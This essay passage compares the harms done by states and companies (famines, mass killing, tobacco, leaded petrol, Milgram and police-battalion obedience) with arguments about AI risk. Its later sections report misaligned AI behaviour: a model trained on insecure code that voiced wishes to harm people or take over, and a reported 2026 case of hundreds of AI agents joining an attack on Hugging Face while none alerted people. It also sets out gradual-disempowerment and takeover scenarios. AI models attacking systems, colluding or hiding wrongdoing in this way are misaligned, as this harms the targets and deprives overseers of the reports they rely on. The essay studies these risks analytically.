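Democracy was less clearly related to how often governments killed. Mass killing was most common in the second most democratic quarter of countries. On average, about 17 percent of countries had an episode in any given decade. After adjusting for income, Easterly and colleagues found a clearly lower risk only in countries with a perfect democracy score for a whole decade, where it was about two thirds lower. In the nineteenth century, the more democratic countries killed more often, mostly while conquering colonies, where the victims had no vote.

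Harff thinks unchecked power permits mass killing but does not cause it. Saudi Arabia has one of the world's most authoritarian governments, yet it executes hundreds of people, not millions. Sri Lanka was a democracy in 1989 and 1990, when its forces killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people while suppressing a rebellion.

Harff, in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, studied 126 civil wars and collapses of government, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. When the other risk factors were present, such killing was three and a half times as likely under an autocracy as under a democracy. *State-Sponsored Mass Murder* finds that involvement in a civil war predicts the start of such killing better than concentrated power does. Wayman and Tago (2010), in *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, found that regime type significantly affects the onset of killing in Rummel's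 data, but not in data limited to genocide and political mass murder. It is therefore fairly safe to say that unconstrained governments carry out the largest killings, but much less certain that they start mass killings more often.

### Nuclear weapons

The good record of democracies is less reassuring about nuclear weapons. At least five of the nine countries that have them hold competitive elections, and the only government that has used them in war was a democracy.

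The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 in January 2025, roughly 2,100 of them on missiles ready for launch at short notice. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could still block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people, though other scientists think less soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

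Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, made a rough estimate of the risk of war in 2008. He assumed that an event capable of starting a serious crisis has a 6 percent chance of happening each year, since there had been about three in fifty years. He gave such an event a one in three chance of growing into something like the Cuban missile crisis. He then put the chance that this would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent, and the chance that using one would lead to all-out war at 10 to 50 percent as well. Multiplying the low figures and then the high ones gives

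$$0.06\times\tfrac13\times0.1\times0.1=0.0002 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.06\times\tfrac13\times0.5\times0.5=0.005$$

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Chance over a century at that rate |
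|---|---|---|
| Hellman, low | 0.02% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.05% | 5% |
| Experts | 0.24% | 22% |
| Hellman, high | 0.5% | 39% |

Hellman and the forecasters estimated the probability of slightly different events, and all of these figures depend heavily on judgement. Few people would accept a new kind of power station that carried even the lowest of these risks.

### Cigarettes

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, including about 1.6 million who breathe other people's smoke.

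In 1950, large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the main American tobacco companies met in December 1953 and agreed to respond together. The next month they published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, denying that anyone had proved the link and promising to cooperate with public health officials. By around 1960, many of their scientists privately accepted that cigarettes cause cancer. The companies kept paying for research that would keep the question open, and an executive at one of them wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades. They appealed, and did not begin publishing corrections in newspapers until 2017.

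The historian Robert Proctor has estimated that one person dies for every million cigarettes smoked, and that the makers earn about one cent of profit per cigarette, or about $10,000 per death.

China's state tobacco monopoly makes about two fifths of the world's cigarettes, and the government depends on it for a good deal of revenue.

### Leaded petrol

General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery that made the compound died of lead poisoning, some of them after violent hallucinations. At a government conference the next year, several doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A committee then found no good reason for a ban. For about the next forty years, most of the research on the danger came from Robert Kehoe,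 a scientist paid by the industry.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist, did the most to end the use of leaded petrol. He was trying to measure the age of the Earth and kept finding modern lead in his samples. In 1965 he published evidence that people were carrying far more lead in their bodies than their ancestors had. American regulators began reducing the use of leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. The United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

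General Motors promoted leaded gasoline because it wanted better engines and had a patent to exploit, and nobody had to pay for the damage to children's intelligence. No executive at the company wanted to cause that damage.

### A company that collected taxes

The East India Company, whose army was once larger than Britain's, did some of its worst damage as a tax collector. It defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and gained the right to collect the province's taxes in 1765. Drought then led to a famine in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor soon afterwards, thought it had killed a third of the population, perhaps ten million people, though some modern historians put the toll far lower. Like Mao's officials, the company's collectors kept demanding payment from people whose harvests had failed. Hastings reported that the company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768,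 before the famine.

India's famines continued after the Crown took over from the East India Company in 1858. Several million people died in one between 1876 and 1878, and two or three million in Bengal in 1943. British officials answered to Parliament by then, but the people starving in India could not vote in British elections. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, and the economist Amartya Sen gives much of the credit to elections and a free press.

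### What people have gained

Average life expectancy worldwide rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 in 2023. The share of people living in extreme poverty fell from about three quarters in 1820 to about one in ten now. States and firms were not solely responsible for these gains, but it is hard to see how people could have made them without large organisations.

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The United States and the Soviet Union supported a World Health Organization campaign against it during the Cold War, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated in 2024 that vaccination programmes against other diseases had saved 154 million lives in fifty years. Governments ran most of these programmes, and companies made most of the vaccines.

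In 1913 the German company BASF began producing ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and fertiliser made this way now helps feed nearly half the world's people. The same process kept Germany supplied with explosives during the First World War.

States have also made people safer from one another. The criminologist Manuel Eisner has estimated that murder was at least ten times as common in much of late medieval Europe as it is today. Better courts and police probably explain part of the fall, though historians argue about how much.

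Even the government responsible for the Great Leap famine has a mixed record. Ó Gráda notes that it had virtually eliminated smallpox, plague and cholera before the famine began. Chinese life expectancy rose from under 40 in 1949 to about 65 in 1980, one of the fastest increases ever recorded. India avoided a famine on this scale but improved ordinary health much more slowly. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen calculated in 1989 that India's higher death rate resulted in more excess deaths every eight years than China's famine had.

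### How long correction took

People eventually stopped or reduced most of these harms, as well as the damage to the ozone layer from CFCs, which were used as refrigerants and in spray cans.

| Harm | Clear warning | Correction | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap famine | Reports of starvation, 1959 | Lower grain quotas and large imports, 1961 | 2 |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Scientific paper, 1974 | International treaty, 1987 | 13 |
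| Smoking in the United States | Cancer studies, 1950 | Half the 1965 smoking rate, about 2005 | 55 |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | Government conference, 1925 | Ban for road vehicles, 1996 | 71 |
| East India Company rule | Bengal famine, 1770 | Takeover by the Crown, 1858 | 88 |

The dates are partly arbitrary, since smoking still kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year and the treaty on CFCs only began to reduce their use. But the speed of correction clearly had little to do with the number of victims. Starvation was visible at once to anyone who went to look, whereas cancer takes decades to develop, and no one can tell which child would have done better at school without lead in the air.

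### Did people survive because they could correct mistakes?

People noticed, argued about and corrected most of these mistakes, but in each case the correction depended on somebody outside the institution who had either independent evidence or greater strength. Patterson did not depend on the lead industry for his living. The American government was more powerful than General Motors, and Parliament was more powerful than the East India Company. Foreign armies stopped the killing in Nazi Germany and in Cambodia.

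China's own leaders corrected the Great Leap. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told a large party conference in 1962 that the famine was mostly man-made. Dikötter describes the Cultural Revolution as Mao's revenge on the colleagues who had opposed him over the Leap, and Liu died in custody in 1969.

Thirteen years was quick for an international treaty, but an AI system that doubled its power every year would become about 8,000 times as powerful in that time. The history of leaded petrol is a fair guide only to AI systems that remain weaker than the governments that regulate them.

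### Failure with human parts

A pessimist could reply that if institutions made of human beings can do this much harm, a machine with no human parts will surely be worse. The Great Leap is the best evidence for this view. The officials who took the grain knew what hunger was, and many came from peasant families, so they understood human values. They took it anyway because they were afraid of their superiors and wanted to be promoted.

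The Holocaust was a different kind of failure, because the German state efficiently did what its leader wanted. It had good direct alignment but no social alignment. Its officials did not send him false reports that misled him about what he was doing. A machine that carried out Hitler's orders would only have made the Holocaust easier, although one that read satellite images of the fields might have avoided China's mistake about the harvest.

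Most governments do not commit mass murder, which the pessimist also has to explain. In the data of Easterly and colleagues, about 83 percent of countries had no episode of it in a typical decade. That's a low standard, but fewer countries would meet it if the problem were hopeless. The largest killings happened where rulers faced few limits, which is a reason to limit power rather than give up on controlling it.

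Those limits mainly protected people who had some influence over the government. Democracies that treated their own voters fairly well killed people in their colonies. Similarly, an AI that faithfully served its owners might be very dangerous to everyone else. If an AI served nobody, all of humanity could be in the position of the people in those colonies.

### Caplan and un-nice governments

Caplan (2016) published a challenge from Yudkowsky, who asked which step of the argument about unfriendly AI he rejected. In his reply, Caplan accepted instrumental convergence and agreed that AI systems would not automatically be nice. But he thought it was flimsy to worry about anything merely because it was not automatically nice, since humanity isn't either. He found dangerously un-nice AI plausible only because many governments would build it on purpose, and this scared him no more than the un-nice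 governments that already exist. He was even slightly reassured by the idea of AI playing a greater role in nuclear politics, because human error and passion had caused so much danger there. (In 1983 the error was a machine's, and a human officer caught it.)

This is weaker than saying that governments are the larger danger. Edge's essay on machine overlords comes closer to that view. It describes superintelligent corporations as welcome but a superintelligent government as much more hazardous, because governments make their own laws and compete through taxation, war and murder. Econlib later quoted Caplan as saying that AI is "no more scary than the human beings behind it", just as a North Korean missile is frightening because of who owns it.

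One commenter noticed a gap in Caplan's reply. If most goals give a machine reasons to seize resources, somebody could build a dangerous one by accident, even without a wicked government. Another commenter had spent years repairing software that corrupted files and hard drives. He always started by restarting the machine and restoring a backup, and he pointed out that we can't do either with the universe.

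Caplan's argument therefore depends on his other claim, that AI will not improve very quickly. He wrote in 2016 that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years. Waymo was selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix by 2020. This is a reason to give less weight to his doubts about speed, though it does not show that progress will be explosive.

Mark Bahner, another of Caplan's readers, was less worried about un-nice governments than about AI. He thought such governments were few, and less intelligent than others because they suppress information. The Great Leap is evidence for the second point, since Mao's government had made it dangerous to tell the truth about the harvest. But AI could help a dictator overcome this weakness by measuring crops from satellite images, so that he would not need honest officials to tell him how much grain there was. He could use this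 information to prevent a famine, or to find grain that peasants had hidden.

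## Institutions made of people

Satellite images might free a dictator from dishonest officials, but somebody would still have to go to the village and take the grain. Many people who reject the comparison between institutions and AI do so because institutions depend on people at every stage. Their argument has four premises:

1. People set an institution's goals, so the goals are things that some people want.
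2. People interpret its orders, and they ignore readings that nobody could have meant.
3. People carry out the orders, and they can refuse.
4. Even the rulers need food, air and somewhere to live, so they have no reason to want a dead planet.

On this argument, the goals of institutions stay within the range of what people want, so the worst goal a government can have is one that a very bad person might have. An AI that plans and acts for itself may satisfy none of the argument's premises, so its goal may lie outside that range.

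Tobacco companies have treated the rest of the world psychopathically, as Arbital puts it, but they consist entirely of people who might refuse if the company tried to turn them into paperclips. A board of directors could conceivably manoeuvre itself into pressing a button that did this, but companies rarely act in unison against the personal interests of every director, employee and shareholder. Executives also face legal punishment as individuals. For example, people who arranged the murder of a rival company's chief executive would risk prison, while their company would get most of the benefit.

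### Setting goals and reading orders

A company's goals are not simply those of its staff. In one online debate, a participant pointed out that IBM does not have the goal of helping an employee named Frieda find a husband. IBM's goal is to make money, which is still the kind of goal people have.

More seriously, the first premise covers only goals. Nobody at General Motors wanted to lower children's intelligence, but leaded petrol did. An institution could in principle destroy the world as a side effect of pursuing an ordinary goal. If human-like goals have kept people safe, it is partly because the people pursuing them noticed the side effects and cared about them, though often very late.

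Institutions rely heavily on employees to interpret rules sensibly. Trade unions sometimes exploit this with a work-to-rule, in which employees do exactly what the rulebook requires and nothing more, and the service soon becomes very slow.

But people can also make an order worse by interpreting it. Hitler often gave only vague instructions. His subordinates guessed what he would want and competed to go further, and they were more dangerous because they understood him very well. The historian Ian Kershaw described this behavior with a phrase from a Nazi official's speech, "working towards the Führer".

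### Arkhipov and Petrov

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had heard nothing from Moscow for days, and the heat inside was almost unbearable. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, happened to be aboard and helped calm him. The submarine surfaced without firing the torpedo. Other Soviet submariners have disputed parts of Orlov's account, so it is uncertain how close the captain came to firing.

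The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov recognised in 1983 is better documented. On 26 September he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

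Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for confirmation even if he had passed on the warning. They later reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date. He said in an interview that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, while he had a civilian education. If he was right, the safeguard depended on who was on duty that night.

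### Whistle-blowers and secrets

Members of an institution can also restrain it by telling outsiders what it is doing. From 1932 the United States Public Health Service observed about 400 black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, even after penicillin became the standard treatment. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, complained to his superiors in 1966 and 1968, but they kept the study going. In 1972 he gave documents to a journalist, and the study ended within months. Its doctors had published results in medical journals throughout its forty years.

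Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17 percent of them. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or changed their duties. In health care, where whistle-blowers can receive a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent elsewhere, which suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

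Large secrets are nevertheless hard to keep. David Robert Grimes estimated how hard in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), using three conspiracies that came to light, including Tuskegee. He put the chance that any one person exposes a secret at roughly p = 4 in a million per year. If N people know it, the chance that it comes out within t years is

$$1-e^{-pNt}$$

By this formula, a secret kept by 125 people has about a 5 percent chance of exposure within a century, and one kept by 2,500 people has the same chance within five years. For 100,000 people, roughly the size of the Manhattan Project, the chance is 70 percent within three years. The American public did not learn of the project until the first bomb fell on Japan, but Soviet spies inside it had been sending secrets to Moscow for years. Grimes could study only conspiracies that were exposed, so he may have overestimated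 how quickly secrets come out.

The formula also assumes that each person decides independently. Copies of one AI model would probably make similar decisions, so adding a thousand copies might hardly raise the chance that one of them talks.

### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram began testing how far ordinary people would obey an authority. He recruited 40 men through newspaper advertisements and letters for what he called a study of memory at Yale University. Each man, as the "teacher," was told to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks rose from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and he soon stopped answering. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue.

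All 40 men went up to 300 volts, and 26 of them (65 percent) continued to 450. Psychiatrists Milgram consulted had expected about one person in a thousand to do so.

Milgram then varied the situation.

| Situation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher has to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | 21% |
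| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to continue | 10% |
| Somebody else gives the shocks while the participant does another task | 93% |

Most jobs in a large institution resemble the last row, because few of the people who help carry out a harmful policy see anyone get hurt. But two people openly refusing led most of the others to refuse. One dissenter can therefore have much more effect than the loss of one worker, provided that others see the refusal.

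Later critics have found serious problems with Milgram's obedience experiments. Gina Perry examined the recordings and notes for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012) and found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people harder, and that many participants suspected a trick. In 2020 she and her colleagues reported that participants who believed the shocks were real had been more likely to refuse, so some of those who obeyed probably did so because they didn't believe they were hurting anyone.

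Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point 70 percent of his participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 percent in the version he copied.

Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher think the participants continued because they believed in the research, not simply because they were obeying. The experimenter's last prompt, "You have no other choice, you must go on", was the only one that was plainly an order, and everyone who heard it in Burger's study refused. These refusals suggest that people may resist direct orders, but they are much less reassuring about institutions, since governments usually give their soldiers and officials a cause to believe in.

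### Reserve Police Battalion 101

On 13 July 1942, a battalion of nearly 500 German reserve policemen, most of them middle-aged men from Hamburg, carried out a massacre in the Polish village of Józefów. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was in tears as he told them to round up the Jews there and shoot the women, children and old people. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it.

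About a dozen stepped forward. Others slipped away or asked to stop after they had started. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the day in *Ordinary Men* (1992) from statements that 210 members of the battalion made to prosecutors in the 1960s and early 1970s. He estimates that 10 to 20 percent of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting. The rest killed about 1,500 people that day. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

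Browning found no sign that anyone suffered serious punishment for refusing. He thinks conformity explains much of what happened, because a man who refused left an unpleasant job to his comrades and seemed to reproach them. Daniel Goldhagen argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men killed because they hated Jews and thought the killing was right. The evidence can't fully settle this, since the witnesses had strong reasons to lie to prosecutors about their motives, but on either account the men's humanity didn't protect their victims.

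The battalion's officers also adapted by later leaving much of the shooting to auxiliaries from the Soviet Union and using the policemen to clear ghettos and guard trains, which the men found easier.

The difference between the battalion and the submarine lies partly in how many people had to agree. Suppose each person independently has a 15 percent chance of refusing. An order that needs all three officers to agree goes ahead about 61 percent of the time, while one that needs any 400 of 500 policemen goes ahead about 99.9 percent of the time. Whether Arkhipov had a formal veto is disputed, but the captain listened to him, whereas Trapp could easily replace the dozen men who stepped forward.

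### Rulers who don't need a future

A ruler usually wants a habitable country, if only because he needs workers and soldiers, but one who expects to die soon may not. On 19 March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's factories, bridges and power supplies. According to Albert Speer, his armaments minister, Hitler said there was no need to consider what the German people would need to survive, since they had proved the weaker side. Speer and many local officials and factory managers obstructed the order because they expected to live in Germany after the war. Most of the destruction Hitler wanted did not happen, though Speer later exaggerated his own part in preventing it.

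Other leaders have found people willing to die with them, or to kill for an apocalypse. In 1978 more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at his settlement in Guyana, most of them from poison. About a third were children, and armed guards surrounded the rest. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader predicted a final war, recruited trained scientists and released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Some people, then, want the world to end. These groups were small, and mainly a lack of means kept them from doing more damage.

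Rulers' need for a habitable world also protects only those with similar needs. According to the conservation organisation WWF, the wild animal populations that scientists monitor shrank by an average of 73 percent between 1970 and 2020. Companies and governments seldom wanted this, but animals could not resign from them or vote against them. A contributor to one online debate argued that people living with a superintelligence would be in the animals' position, not that of a company's customers.

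### Human goals and humane ones

As someone said in the earlier discussion of the state in its boxes, humans did everything we call inhumane. A human-shaped goal is any goal that some person might have, and people have wanted to enslave or exterminate others. Having human-shaped goals limits what an institution is likely to aim at, but it protects much better against extinction than against cruelty, because a human torturer has a reason to keep victims alive and suffering that an AI that wanted paperclips would lack.

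Another participant in the discussion asked whether we should trust an AI made from copies of human minds more than one that developed on its own. The AI made from copies would at least start with familiar human motives, including the worst ones. Today's language models are somewhere in between, because they learn from human writing but are not copies of human minds.

### Do language models inherit human values?

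A language model first learns to predict how a text will continue. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that these predictions depend implicitly on the values that guided the people who wrote the texts. A story about a man who betrays a friend usually continues differently from one about a man who keeps his word, and a model has to learn the difference to predict either.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training data, and that developers then select and refine one of them, the helpful Assistant. Anthropic, where they work, says that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

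The best evidence for this comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling users it was insecure, and the model also began saying that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a malicious character might secretly write insecure code, so this training makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the user asks for insecure code during the training, writing it is not a sign of malice, and the wider effect disappears.

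They also mention a Claude model that ran a small vending business and told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. In another test, researchers wrote the start of a sentence about a secret goal, and Claude completed it with the goal of making paperclips. Claude apparently picked up this goal, the standard example of an inhuman one, from human writing about AI.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will produce strange drives because it rewards behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having offspring and produced a species that invented contraception. But early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to adopt as a goal, whereas a language model has concepts of honesty and kindness that it could adopt. The same concepts also let it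 portray a liar convincingly.

Grace also questions how accurate training has to be. Yudkowsky had argued that omitting one item from a list of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, could lead to a terrible future. She compares this to drawing a face from memory and forgetting the nose, a mistake that image generators trained on many photographs almost never make. People's values also differ, so an AI whose values are no further from yours than another person's need not be worse than a human ruler.

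Soares replied that he would be more impressed if the image a system considered most face-like looked like a human face. This is a good test, because a superintelligence might search very hard for whatever best satisfied its goal. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that a classifier would recognise with high confidence. They found patterns that looked like static or wallpaper to people, but that the classifier labelled as animals or objects with over 99 percent confidence. Image generators don't search in this way, and they will normally draw an ordinary cat if you ask for the most cat-like picture possible. How close a model's goals stay to human ones may therefore depend on how hard the model pursues them.

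### Measuring a model's values

Several recent studies have used psychologists' questionnaires to compare models' values with people's. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) instructed models to answer as people with particular values. In humans, ten basic values form a rough circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare, on opposite sides. The answers from all the models reproduced the circle. This shows that models can reproduce how human values fit together, but a model could do this by playing a role, without holding the values it expresses.

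*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 106 models, each asked 150,000 questions, with survey data from about 95,000 people. The models formed a tight cluster at or beyond the edge of the human range. On the study's scale, the two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most of the models were further than that from even the closest country. The human group they most resembled, about a tenth of the respondents, valued excitement, power and independence.

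Comparing models with national averages exaggerates how much they differ from people, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that models are less human than Yudkowsky's critics hope. A country's average hides the differences among its citizens, so an unusual person might also be further from every national average than any two countries are from each other. The questionnaires record only what models answer, and those answers are mostly positions that some people hold.

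Developers do not fully control which human values a model acquires. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) examined ten reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured "agency", roughly ambition and competence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion", roughly warmth and concern for others. This happened even when both had learned from the same human preferences, because the difference came from their earlier training on text.

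In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published reasoning from o3, an OpenAI model trained heavily to get results, that repeated words such as "illusions" and "marinade" in ways no human writer would. This may be harmless shorthand, but it suggests that such training can move a model away from the text it first learned from. Marks and colleagues leave open whether some other agency lies behind the Assistant, and whether their account will still hold under more intensive training.

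### Would a group of AIs contain an Arkhipov?

In July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that a handful considered alerting people but none did. This counts against the hope that AI systems will report one another. It is weaker evidence that they differ from people, since by Grimes's estimate a group of 1,200 humans would have about one chance in 200 of exposing a secret in a year. About 500 agents did not join, but that did not stop the attack, just as the dozen men who refused to shoot at Józefów did not stop the massacre.

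Companies could train AI systems to object and to report wrongdoing, and they could give one system the power to stop another. They could copy a system that dissents well as easily as one that obeys, whereas an army cannot copy its officers. But if copies of the same model filled every post, they would all share its blind spots. Using models from several companies would help only if those models judged differently, and the 106 models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave rather similar answers.

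## Institutions that no longer need people

The Soviet navy could not crew a submarine without people, so it had to put up with officers who might refuse an order. Rulers who care nothing for their subjects have likewise had to feed, teach and pay many of them, because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed customers. One participant in an online debate concluded gloomily that democracy works only because contented, educated people produce more, so a state can take more from them, and that human-level AI would end this. Another thought it was good news because a profitable arrangement is stable, but this arrangement is profitable only while people do most of the producing.

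### Ten supporters or a million

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, sets out a theory of when rulers look after their people. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a military dictatorship the coalition may be a few generals, and in a democracy it is roughly half the voters. The ruler can pay these supporters privately or spend the money on things that benefit everybody.

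Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend in a country of three million people. He can share it among his supporters or build clinics and roads worth $2,000 to every citizen.

| | 10 supporters | 1,000,000 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for each supporter | $100 million | $1,000 |
| Value of clinics and roads to each supporter | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| What the supporters prefer | Cash | Clinics and roads |

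If a ruler has more than 500,000 supporters, they prefer the clinics, because each would get less than $2,000 in cash. The clinics are worth $6 billion to the country in either case, but a ruler with ten supporters would probably lose his job if he built them, so he could decide against them without being a worse man than the other ruler.

He may not even have to pay the ten very much. Suppose he could have picked them from any of 1,000 officers. A general who helps a rival into power then has about one chance in 100 of a lasting place among the rival's ten, so a future share of $100 million is worth only $1 million to him on average. The ruler can keep his loyalty for slightly more than that and put about $990 million in a foreign bank. (The full theory also counts what the rival would pay for the coup itself, which makes loyalty more expensive.)

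The theory is hard to test because countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, which differ from dictatorships in many other ways. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the main published results disappear after a proper adjustment for democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues ran new tests and maintained that coalition size still mattered.

Technology can change how many supporters a ruler needs. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an example from the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power became less concentrated. The pattern is loose, since the kings of Assyria had iron weapons and a large army but shared very little power with their soldiers. Still, rulers do sometimes grant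 political rights in return for military service. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered its voting age to 18, partly because people found it hard to justify drafting men who could not vote. A government that fought with drones instead of soldiers would not have this reason to extend the vote.

### Oil wealth and democracy

Oil gives a government an income that depends little on its citizens' work, so oil states offer some evidence about what rulers do when they need people less. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He suggested three reasons. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, and they can afford more police and soldiers. The oil industry also employs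 few people, so it doesn't create the large skilled workforce that often demands a say in government.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They pointed out that oil states might be undemocratic for reasons that predated oil, so they followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800. They found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

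Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in 2014. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries, but governments then nationalised the industry. Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after nationalisation. This is what we would expect if the harm comes from giving rulers an income of their own. It also means the case now rests on a few decades of evidence.

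Kevin Tsui studied oil discoveries, which depend more on geology than on politics. He estimated in 2011 that finding 100 billion barrels left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its expected level after three decades. Iraq started with about that much oil, but very few countries have found as much.

Some oil states treat their people far better than others. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats share the money when they fear a revolt, and Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power during one in 1970.

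Drago and Laine suggest that we will know AI is having a similar effect when governments get their revenue the way oil and mining states do. Their own figures cast doubt on this test. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, yet Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, while nearly three quarters of Congolese live on less than $2.15 a day. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil.

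A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still serve them if they can vote it out or overthrow it. But an election can remove it only if soldiers and officials accept the result, and a revolt has to have some chance of success.

### How AI could remove the need for people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its institutions even if no AI system tried to seize power. According to the paper, institutions serve people largely because they depend on people to function, though people also influence them deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting. We easily overlook this dependence because we have never seen a state or an economy without it.

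People are both the economy's workers and its customers. About 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues say people might live comfortably on shares or state benefits while having less and less say over what the economy produces or, at worst, might struggle to buy food in a booming economy. For example, if a company can earn $5,000 a year from a hectare of solar panels that power its computers, it will outbid a farmer who can earn $500 from growing wheat there.

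Competition pushes companies to rely less on people even if nobody likes the result. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to use AI.

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, stories and customs, which spread between people and compete for their attention. Harmful beliefs can spread too, but one that killed everybody who held it would soon disappear. It could still do great harm before then, as Jim Jones's teachings did to his followers. Beliefs that kill people would be more likely to survive if AI systems could spread them among themselves.

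An early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People posted their conversations online, and these ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it is a piece of culture that spreads partly because machines can easily reproduce it.

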